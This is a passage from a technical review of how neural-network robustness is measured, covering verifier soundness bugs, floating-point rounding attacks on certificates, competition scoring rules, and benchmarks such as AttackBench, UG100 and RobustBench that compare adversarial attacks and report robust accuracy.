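| Network | Planted cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
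| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the lower is for splitting the input range and the higher is for splitting on the states of the network's units.

The false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces patches of its input with their averages, and auto_LiRPA calculated bounds as if the distance from one patch to the next always equaled the width of a patch. When the two differed, it gave wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though Marabou's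 developers suspect the interaction with the quadratic-programming part of the commercial solver Gurobi.

The pooling bug also shows that agreement between verifiers can be misleading. Anyone who had checked α,β-CROWN's proofs with NeuralSAT would have seen two well-established tools agree on a false result.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but on the average-pooling networks they proved nothing, even for inputs without planted counterexamples. This kind of test looks for false proofs, so a tool that never returns "proved" can't fail it. The 2024 version of Marabou also didn't support the vision transformers on which the older version had failed.

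The verifiers found some of the hidden counterexamples. On the two networks with sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN refuted an average of 65% of the cases when it split the input range, although one of these networks had only one case. So splitting can help a verifier find counterexamples that millions of gradient steps missed.

### What a verifier can get wrong and still pass

Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to find out how large a bug has to be before the benchmark reveals it. In one experiment, they shrank the perturbation budget and all the bounds inside the network by a fixed share. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. In another, they made the verifiers discard a random share of the new subproblems at every split. The first false proof appeared at 38% to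 45%, so a verifier that silently discarded a third of them would probably have passed on these networks.

This suggests that SoundnessBench is good at finding gross errors but often misses small ones. Bounds usually have some slack, so a verifier whose bounds are somewhat too narrow can still fail to complete a false proof within the time limit.

Another kind of test doesn't need a counterexample. ACT compares the bounds that a verifier computes inside a network with the values the network produces at sampled inputs. Suppose the toy network's input ranges from −0.6 to 0.6 and a faulty verifier computes an upper bound of 0.3 for ReLU(x). The network has no counterexample in this range, so no attack on its output could reveal the mistake. But a random input has a 25% chance of being above 0.3, so a few samples would almost certainly expose it. This kind of check could well have caught the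 pooling bug too.

VNN-COMP also has a benchmark called SAT ReLU, whose correct answers are known in advance. It translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof by Marro and Lombardi does. Half of the formulas have a solution and half have none, so the benchmark can reveal false refutations as well as false proofs. However, its networks have only one hidden layer and wouldn't have triggered the pooling bug.

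A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing method for producing them works only with a particular verifier. Until proof checking is widespread, tests with hidden counterexamples have the advantage that they work on any verifier.

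### Rounding errors can invalidate a proof

Some false certificates come from rounding errors rather than programming mistakes. The proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of 1. In the 64-bit format, the result is 1.

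Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to refute claims by MIPVerify, the solver that supplied the exact distances in UG100. They took test images on which MIPVerify had declared the network robust, and attacked them in three steps:

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust. Ideally, making it darker by another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
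2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the norm ball where the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that point, about 0.0000002 per pixel, and kept those that reduced the margin.

The changes in the last step are so small that they hardly affect the network in exact arithmetic. They do change the rounding errors, which can be enough to push the margin below zero. As rounding errors depend on how the software carries out the network's convolutions, Jia and Rinard attacked five implementations, with 32 images from each dataset:

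| Implementation | MNIST: false claims found | CIFAR-10: false claims found |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Processor, default method | 3 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The attacks succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, was the easiest to exploit. In 18 cases the random changes weren't needed, because the network already misclassified the point from MIPVerify.

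All 82 false claims concern darkened images that Jia and Rinard had tuned to the limit of robustness. Few ordinary test images are that close to the limit, so rounding probably has little effect on a certified accuracy or on the average distances in UG100. The risk is greater when an adversary chooses the input, as with Counter-Attack, but on an ordinary network the adversary would change the radius only slightly.

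An incomplete verifier has some protection because its bounds are loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false certificates there. Jia and Rinard still obtained a false certificate from it by designing the network themselves. In exact arithmetic, one hidden unit of this network always returns zero and the rival class has a constant score of $10^{-7}$, so CROWN certified the network. Rounding errors lifted the hidden unit's output above $10^{-7}$ and changed the predicted class on all five implementations.

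One remedy for rounding errors is to verify with a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. This may well be enough for an ordinary network, but Jia and Rinard reject it as a guarantee because someone who designs the network can make the errors arbitrarily large. They see more promise in networks that use only coarse multiples of fixed numbers, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

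### One network, different results

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 is 1, but adding the 1 before subtracting gives 0. The order in which a computer adds a long sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, and practical soundness, which concerns the results the deployed program can produce.

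Researchers added backdoors to an MNIST network so that it would behave normally on some computers and misclassify almost everything on others. Each backdoor contains a sum whose result depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. With one of these backdoors, the network's accuracy on a graphics card was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

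Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images, since the backdoor could change every answer.

| Backdoor | Where it was active | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | at 32 bits or at 64 bits, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
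| Order, hardest | none of the 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The failures on the precision backdoor are serious for anyone who verifies a network at one precision and runs it at another. The hardest order backdoor is less worrying in practice because it needs an order of addition that none of the eight environments used. Szász and colleagues still count it because listing all the orders a complex system might use is very difficult.

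Their theory also shows that certificates hold if a program always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Interval bounds then cover the program's actual output. A certificate could therefore state the environment for which it is valid. Attacks have the advantage that an evaluator can run them on the deployed program itself, so any adversarial example they find is a real error of that program as it runs, with its own rounding.

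### When a counterexample counts

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. A tool may compute a margin just below zero while the competition's computer gets one just above zero. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP therefore accepted small violations of the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can be true as stated and false once the limits are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both would count as correct.

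The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie within the stated input limits, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it using a fixed software version. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the output misses a violation by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses points.

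The toy network, with original input 0 and margin 0.8 − |x|, shows how the rule works:

| Budget | Submitted point | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.05 | correct, and refutes any claimed proof |
| 0.79995 | 0.79995 | 0.00005 | full points, but doesn't refute a proof |
| 0.79995 | 0.80000 | 0 | incorrect, because the point is outside the budget |

In the middle row the network is robust, so a tool that wrongly claims a violation gets as many points as one that proves the property. The organisers accept this to avoid penalising tools for valid counterexamples that the organisers' computer evaluates slightly differently. They also acknowledge that their reference result is rounded, so the verdict on a very close case can still depend on the software they chose.

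Rounding is unlikely to explain the false proofs on SoundnessBench. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks so that the wrong class leads by about 0.01 at the planted points, a hundred times the competition's tolerance.

### Attacks that use the certificate

An attack can also help measure how tight a correct certificate is. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed an attack that uses certificates to speed up the search for the nearest adversarial example. They tested it mainly on classifiers with randomized smoothing.

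Their attack computes a certified radius at every point it visits. No point within that radius has a different class, so the attack steps slightly further than the radius, up to a maximum step size. Once it reaches a different class, it computes the certified radius there too. Every point within that radius is also an adversarial example, so the attack can move back towards the original input by almost the whole radius. It repeats this to make the change to the input smaller.

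On the toy network, suppose the attack starts at 0.1, as PGD did earlier, and steps 5% further than the radius from interval bounds. The radius at 0.1 is 0.4, so the attack moves by 0.42 to 0.52. There the radius is 0.28, and a step of 0.294 takes the attack to 0.814, which is in class B. The radius at 0.814 is 0.014, so the attack moves back by 95% of that, to about 0.801. PGD also took three steps but stopped at 0.85, much further from the true boundary at 0.8.

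These are the results for smoothed classifiers with noise of σ = 0.5. Sizes are $\ell_2$ distances, and all columns except the success rate cover only successful attacks.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median size | Excess over certified radius | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | certification-aware | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
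| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |

The new attack found smaller changes and was several times faster. Cullen and colleagues report that it produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks. But it succeeded less often than PGD on all three datasets. On ImageNet with σ = 1.0, its success rate was 52%, compared with 91% for PGD. If it failed mainly on the more robust images, its median change on ImageNet would be misleadingly small. Comparing the changes with the certified radius partly corrects for this, and the new attack still does better on that measure. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates are similar, its median changes were between 7% and 15% smaller than PGD's across both noise levels.

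On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier's decision boundary is thus typically between the certified radius and 1.56 times that radius. Even a perfect attack can leave a sizeable excess over the certified radius, which would be about 31% on the smoothed toy classifier from the previous section.

This attack is a poor choice for finding false certificates because it assumes that certificates are correct and skips the regions they cover. An evaluator who suspects a bug should run an ordinary attack inside the certified radius. With randomized smoothing, a single adversarial example inside that radius wouldn't prove a bug, since the method allows a small share of false certificates. Finding many more false certificates than the stated error rate allows would prove one.

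### Should certificates be secret?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates can make a system less secure. Users may expect a system to show a certified radius next to each answer as a sign of confidence, and an attacker could use those radii to find smaller changes that are harder to detect. Hiding only the radius wouldn't help with randomized smoothing, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and the noise level can calculate it. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class, without the certificate or the class probabilities.

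Their attack doesn't break any certificate, as they acknowledge. Every adversarial example it finds is outside the certified radius, where the certificate gives no guarantee. Making the certificate public therefore doesn't reduce protection within that radius.

Keeping certificates secret would also make little difference in most of Cullen and colleagues' experiments, because the attacker can compute gradients of the smoothed classifier and knows the noise level, which is enough to calculate the certificates. Secrecy would matter more against an attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers. Cullen and colleagues expect that such an attacker would first have to build a substitute model, which would take considerable effort, but they leave testing this protection to future work.

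Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for false certificates. A reasonable compromise might be to withhold the radius for each live input but publish the certified accuracy on a test set, together with the network and the verifier's results. An attacker can learn almost nothing about the radius of a new input from certified accuracy alone. Publishing the network does give attackers more information, so an operator who can't accept that risk could let independent testers examine the network and the certificates in confidence.

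## How do benchmarks compare attacks?

The choice of attack can change a robustness figure considerably. On UG100's MNIST networks, PGD alone overestimated the decision boundary distance by 11%, compared with about 4% for a pool of seven attacks. Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it outperforms earlier ones, but Cinà and colleagues point out that these comparisons use different networks, code and amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, runs the same test on 102 implementations of 20 attacks.

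### What a fair comparison has to fix

To compare two attacks, a benchmark must run them on the same networks and inputs, because an attack that works well against one defence can fail against another. It must also use the same norm for both, since a perturbation with a small $\ell_2$ norm may still change single pixels a lot.

It is harder to give every attack the same amount of computation. Researchers often give every attack the same number of steps, but a step of one attack can take much more computation than a step of another, and some attacks also restart or search for their own settings. Cinà and colleagues therefore count queries, counting one for each forward run of the network and one for each backward computation of a gradient.

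The measure of success matters too. Papers usually report a success rate at one budget for fixed-budget attacks and a median distance for minimum-norm attacks, and nobody can compare a rate with a distance. Even among success rates, the order of the attacks can depend on the budget. *SDM* (2026) introduces a new attack for evaluating robustness, and Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists its success rates beside those of two older attacks:

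| $\ell_\infty$ budget | SDM | Carlini & Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 33.21% | 32.59% | 31.81% |
| 8/255 | 58.79% | 56.28% | 57.28% |
| 12/255 | 80.16% | 77.33% | 79.79% |
| 16/255 | 92.63% | 90.89% | 92.93% |
| 20/255 | 97.92% | 97.14% | 98.27% |
| 24/255 | 99.46% | 99.25% | 99.60% |

SDM leads up to 12/255 and APGD from 16/255 upward. Averaged over the six budgets, SDM is ahead by 0.4 percentage points.

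Averaging accuracy over attacks is a mistake when the aim is to measure a network's robustness. Robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy that any attack leaves, and the average can be far above that. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeat the criticism that DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, made this mistake.

A comparison also needs a reference. An attack that finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.030 has done well if the nearest one is at 0.029 and badly if it is at 0.010. AttackBench and UG100 differ most in how they choose this reference.

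### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench uses five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. One network in each group has no defence. Most of the others were adversarially trained, but the CIFAR-10 group also includes a certified defence and k-winners-take-all, the defence with misleading gradients. The attacks run on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps with one forward and one backward pass each. A wrapper around the network counts the queries. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running without an error but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example, because some implementations return their last point even if an earlier one was closer to the original image. Cinà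 and colleagues do not change the attacks' code or default settings, except to shorten most versions of the Carlini & Wagner attack to fit the limit.

AttackBench also searches for the smallest distance at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds, by running the attack at ten budgets per image. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget until the attack succeeds. If an attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, the six remaining runs repeatedly halve the interval between 4/255 and 8/255 until it is a sixteenth of a brightness step wide. Each run gets only about 200 queries, or 100 steps, which puts fixed-budget attacks at some disadvantage.

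### Local and global optimality

For each attack and network, AttackBench plots the accuracy that the attack leaves against the budget. A better attack has a lower curve. The reference is the curve of an imaginary best attack that, for every image, finds the smallest distance that any tested attack found. Let $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy under attack a, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no accuracy at all. The local optimality of attack a is

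$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*},\qquad A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

where $A_*$ is the same area for the best attack. (The published formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in place of ρ, apparently a misprint, because the explanation beside it refers to accuracy on unaltered images.) An attack scores 1 if it matches the best attack on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over M networks:

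$$\xi_a^{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_{a,m}$$

For example, four correctly classified images might have best known distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while an attack finds distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The accuracy ρ is 1 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 4, so the rectangle $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ has an area of 4.

| Budget range | Accuracy under the best attack | Accuracy under the tested attack |
|---|---|---|
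| 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 to 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 to 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Area | 2.5 | 2.75 |

The score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83.

The attack's worst result, on the fourth image, doesn't affect this score. The attack found a distance of 8 when the best was 4, but the curve stops at 4, so the score would be the same if it had found the best distance or nothing at all. The score falls short only because of the third image. More generally, errors on the most robust images have little effect on the score.

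A single very robust image can also raise the score. If a fifth image had a best known distance of 40, $\varepsilon_0$ would rise to 40 and the score to 145/150, or 0.97, although the attack did no better on the first four. So a score of 0.97 doesn't mean an attack's distances are typically 3% too large, and scores from different networks aren't on quite the same scale, even though global optimality averages them.

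### Rankings by norm

The table gives the two highest global optimality scores in each norm, as percentages. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of input entries that change.

| Norm | CIFAR-10: best | CIFAR-10: next | ImageNet: best | ImageNet: next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
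| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9 | APGD, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 | Targeted APGD, 98.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | Targeted APGD, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

σ-zero, FMN, PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that look for the smallest change. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it competes well with minimum-norm attacks despite its short runs. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

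The highest-scoring attack is not always the most practical choice. In the $\ell_1$ norm on ImageNet, PDPGD scored only 0.7 points less than APGD and took about a third of the time. The $\ell_0$ attack VFGA was quick on both datasets, but its success rate fell from 94% on CIFAR-10 to 64% on ImageNet, even with no limit on the size of the change.

The quality of the reference that AttackBench scores attacks against varies by norm. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues tested 6 implementations in the $\ell_0$ norm, 21 in $\ell_1$, 42 in $\ell_2$ and 33 in $\ell_\infty$. σ-zero has only five competitors in $\ell_0$, so its own results largely set the reference it is scored against. On ImageNet they tested only 35 implementations in total, after dropping some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The smaller pool may partly explain why the top scores are higher on ImageNet, and the selection could have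 excluded an attack that works well only there. These counts give 650 combinations of implementation and network, but the paper reports 815.

An attack that ranks low on its own can still be useful in a pool. Foolbox's version of the Brendel & Bethge attack was among the worst in three norms on CIFAR-10, with a score of 32.0 in $\ell_\infty$. In UG100, removing this attack weakened the pool more on MNIST than removing any other. AttackBench ranks each attack alone, and four of its five best $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 are PGD or close relatives of it (targeted APGD, APGD, BIM and PGD). An evaluator who combined the top few might therefore get several attacks that miss the same adversarial examples. Cinà and colleagues could use the distances they already have to measure each attack's contribution, by removing one attack at a time from the reference.

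### The same attack in different code

Some of the largest differences in AttackBench are between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_1$ norm, the original APGD code scored 90.9, and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 25.6. ART starts the attack from five random points at every perturbation budget, while the original starts from one. The extra restarts use up the queries before the search reaches the smaller budgets. ART's low score reflects a default setting that is poorly suited to this test. An evaluator who runs the attack at one perturbation budget without a query limit might not see such a loss.

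APGD's score on ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm also varied by implementation, from 97.0 in the AdvLib library to 39.1 in the original code. Cinà and colleagues observe that AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio by default and the original uses cross-entropy. But the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10, so the loss function may not be the only cause. For the $\ell_2$ norm, the paper reports two conflicting scores for the original code, 36.2 in the text and 95.9 in the results table, which groups it with AdvLib's version.

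Small inefficiencies also matter when queries are limited. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini & Wagner attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the scores first would need only one backward pass.

The extended version of the paper lists five programming problems:

- The original Brendel & Bethge code crashes if any of its starting points is not misclassified.
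- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in the $\ell_1$ norm because the code has no case for it.
- ART's version of JSMA, an attack on few pixels, can't search for an arbitrary wrong class.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes in the $\ell_0$ norm during its projection step.

The conference version names only the Brendel & Bethge, DeepFool and FMN problems, although its introduction also gives the total as five. The JSMA entry is more a missing feature than an error. An implementation that runs normally but returns distances that are too large does more harm than one that crashes, because a crash is easy to notice, while the overly large distances make the network look more robust than it is.

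### Best known or proven distances

AttackBench's reference comes from attacks, so each of its distances is an upper bound on the true minimum distance. A short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), calls the pooled curve a "lower bound on robustness". The pooled curve is lower than the curve of any single attack, but the true robust accuracy can be lower still. The same paper describes models as "certified" by attacks, though attacks do not prove robustness.

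AttackBench's reference distances for the k-winners-take-all network are probably poor. All of its attacks rely on gradients, which are misleading on this network. Together, the 33 $\ell_\infty$ implementations can make at most 66,000 queries per image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used about two million evaluations per image to break this defence. An attack could score close to 1 on such a network and still find distances far from the true ones.

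UG100 avoids this problem because a solver proved that no closer adversarial example exists, to within a small tolerance. Suppose the true distances in the example above are 1, 2, 2.4 and 4, and a new attack finds all of them. The next table shows how each benchmark would treat the result.

| Attack | Distances found | Local optimality before the new attack | Local optimality after it | Average overestimate of the true distance |
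|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested attack | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 42% |
| Previous best | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 6% |
| New attack | 1, 2, 2.4, 4 | – | 1.00 | 0% |

The new attack becomes part of AttackBench's reference, so the other attacks' scores fall even though their results haven't changed. AttackBench stores the old distances, so it can update the ranking without running the old attacks again. In UG100 the reference stays fixed, and the previous best attack would have shown an error of 6% from the start.

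A perfect AttackBench score means that no tested attack has found a closer adversarial example on any image. The score doesn't depend on the true distances, so the new attack would still have scored 1.00 if the third true distance had been 1.5. On UG100, an average overestimate of zero means that no closer adversarial example exists. An attack that reports a clearly smaller distance than AttackBench's reference has improved on the best result so far, but a clearly smaller distance than UG100's reference means that the solver, the attack or the arithmetic is wrong.

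UG100 has proofs only for networks with at most two hidden layers and only in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Rankings on such networks may not hold for larger ones. DeepFool was the best single attack on UG100's CIFAR-10 networks, but none of its implementations is among AttackBench's five best in that norm, and Foolbox's version scored 46.8. The different query limits and scoring rules may explain part of this difference. A new attack that does well on both benchmarks has better support than one tested on either alone, because UG100 measures how close it comes to the true distance on small networks and AttackBench compares it with other attacks on networks of realistic size.

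### RobustBench

RobustBench ranks defences instead of attacks. Its leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet evaluate more than 120 models. It fixes the perturbation budget at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for both CIFAR datasets and at 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images on which the earlier ones failed.

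To keep this test reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and don't run an optimisation for each input. These conditions exclude many, but not all, of the defences that had earlier appeared robust to standard attacks. AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, compared with the 52.4% the network's inventors had reported. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, had caused much of the drop, so Croce and colleagues ran it again with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished.

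RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, and it publishes the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has reached on each network. Anyone who develops a new attack can therefore compare it with the strongest earlier results on many networks. If the new attack lowers a network's accuracy below the published figure, it has found adversarial examples that all the earlier evaluations missed.

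The leaderboard is much less useful for comparing attacks in general. It covers one perturbation budget per norm and dataset, doesn't give competing attacks the same number of queries, and reports a single figure for all of AutoAttack. A new attack might beat that figure only because it ran a hundred times longer. If AutoAttack already succeeds on an image within the budget, an attack that finds a much smaller change to that image doesn't affect the leaderboard.

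### Tuning, saturation and a narrow choice of tests

Researchers have often tested new $\ell_\infty$ attacks on only two defended networks per dataset, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks fit these networks too closely. In 2021 the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three of 10,000 test images. A difference that small is almost no evidence of how the two attacks would do on a new network.

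AttackBench tests attacks on more networks, but its networks and images are public too. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tune an attack to them or store the answers in its code, and they suggest a hidden test set as a check. Another risk is that developers can add an attack by sharing a file of results, and an understated distance in that file would lower the scores of every other attack. If developers had to submit the adversarial examples, the organisers could confirm each distance by running the network once.

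Scores near the maximum leave little room to tell attacks apart. On ImageNet in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the five best attacks score between 97.0 and 99.2. They nearly match the pool, but their scores would be just as high if they all missed the same adversarial examples. The hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench could serve as a further test.

The query limit also favours quick attacks. The region-by-region attack did far better than PGD on some MNIST networks, but it could not succeed within 2,000 queries if it needed most of its hours of computation. Someone checking a single important network might still prefer it.

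All three benchmarks test attacks on image classifiers and measure changes to the images in simple norms. UG100 uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, and AttackBench uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues name malware detection and attacks that don't use gradients as possible extensions.

Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard for AttackBench when their paper appeared in April 2025, but the benchmark's website gives the same totals as the paper, 20 attacks and 102 implementations. According to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, nobody changed RobustBench's code between the end of March and the end of August 2025.

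### Benchmarks for other kinds of attacker

Some newer benchmarks test attackers with less access or more freedom. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares transfer attacks, which compute adversarial examples on one network and try them on others. One of its comparisons uses examples computed on a ResNet-50 against targets that include both ordinary and defended networks. A high score shows that an attack can threaten systems whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know. A low score is little evidence of how close the target's adversarial examples are to the original images. The guided denoiser, for example, withstood transferred examples but not a direct attack.

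AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark for AI agents, scores whoever designs the attack, so it isn't restricted to a fixed list of attacks, but it has other biases. Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of work on each, so the benchmark favours defences whose code still runs. They also warn that a successful attack doesn't prove the defence itself is broken, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

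Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a language model could have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues gave models the relevant attack papers and found no significant improvement, so they considered prior exposure a minor concern at the time. That test is weak evidence about today's agents, which are much better at turning a paper into working code. Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* contains logs of the attempts by model and defence, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the newest model. Other researchers can use the logs to check whether an attempt failed because the defence held or because the agent never got the code to run.

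## What should a robustness claim based on attacks report?

Benchmarks help an evaluator choose strong attacks, but the evaluator must still decide what to conclude about images on which every attack failed. Views differ on whether such images may count towards a certificate, and these views lead to different headline figures for the same network.

### Proofs, estimates and brackets

The strictest view is that only a proof can certify robustness. ISO/IEC comes close to this view in its standard on formal methods. It accepts that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but adds that "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". Goodfellow relies on the same distinction when he says that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. A report that follows this view gives the certified accuracy and any counterexamples, and doesn't count an image as robust merely because it survived an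 attack. ISO/IEC still allows for other evidence, since it calls formal methods complementary to other methods and acknowledges that they can have trouble with large networks.

Marro and Lombardi argue that where a proof would take too many resources, sufficiently powerful heuristic attacks could determine local robustness "with great accuracy", though without formal guarantees. On this view, a report could give an estimated robust accuracy, as long as it also gave the attack's measured error on networks whose exact distances are known. Wang and colleagues prefer testing and statistical methods because verification suits only small networks. This preference is in some tension with their own judgment that bounds from attacks are too loose to be meaningful.

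An evaluator can also report attacks and proofs together, giving a range that contains the exact robustness value. This follows Wang and colleagues' survey, which treats formal verification as a source of lower bounds and adversarial testing as a source of upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST result and Melis and colleagues' comparison of AutoAttack with α,β-CROWN already take this form.

Upper and lower bounds can be too far apart to be useful. Marro and Lombardi chose not to use bounds in place of exact distances for UG100, because either bound could be arbitrarily far from the true value, which they needed to measure the attacks' errors. Bounds are enough for someone who only wants to know whether robust accuracy exceeds 50%, provided that 50% doesn't lie between them.

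### One test, several headline figures

Suppose an evaluator tests a network on 1,000 images, and the network classifies 900 of them correctly. Attacks break 300 of the 900, a verifier proves 520 robust, and 80 stay undecided. If the verifier is sound, robust accuracy on these images lies between 52% and 60%. The same counts can produce several other figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Relation to robust accuracy |
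|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 520 / 1,000 | 52% | lower bound |
| Accuracy under attack | 600 / 1,000 | 60% | upper bound |
| Proved share, leaving out undecided images | 520 / 920 | 56.5% | not a bound |
| Share of correct answers that survive the attacks | 600 / 900 | 66.7% | different denominator |

The 56.5% is misleading because it is accurate only if the undecided images are like the others, and the verifier failed on them because they were difficult. The 66.7% is accurate for the images the network classifies correctly, but anyone who reads it as robust accuracy will think the network is more robust than it can possibly be.

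The proofs also give a lower bound on the attacks' success rate. The attacks missed at most 80 fragile images, meaning correctly classified images that have adversarial examples, so they broke at least 79% of them (300 of 380). The verifier proved at least 87% of the robust images robust (520 of 600). Without a verifier, all 600 surviving images could in principle be fragile, and the evaluator could only say that robust accuracy is at most 60%.

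A calibrated attack can help estimate how many of the undecided images are robust. Suppose the attacks, run with a larger budget, find adversarial examples for 25 of the 80 at distances less than 4% above ε. An evaluator who knows that the attacks usually overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example by about 4% might count these 25 images as fragile and estimate robust accuracy at 57.5%. This estimate assumes that the attacks' average error is the same on this network as on the networks where it was measured, so the report should include the bracket as well as the estimate.

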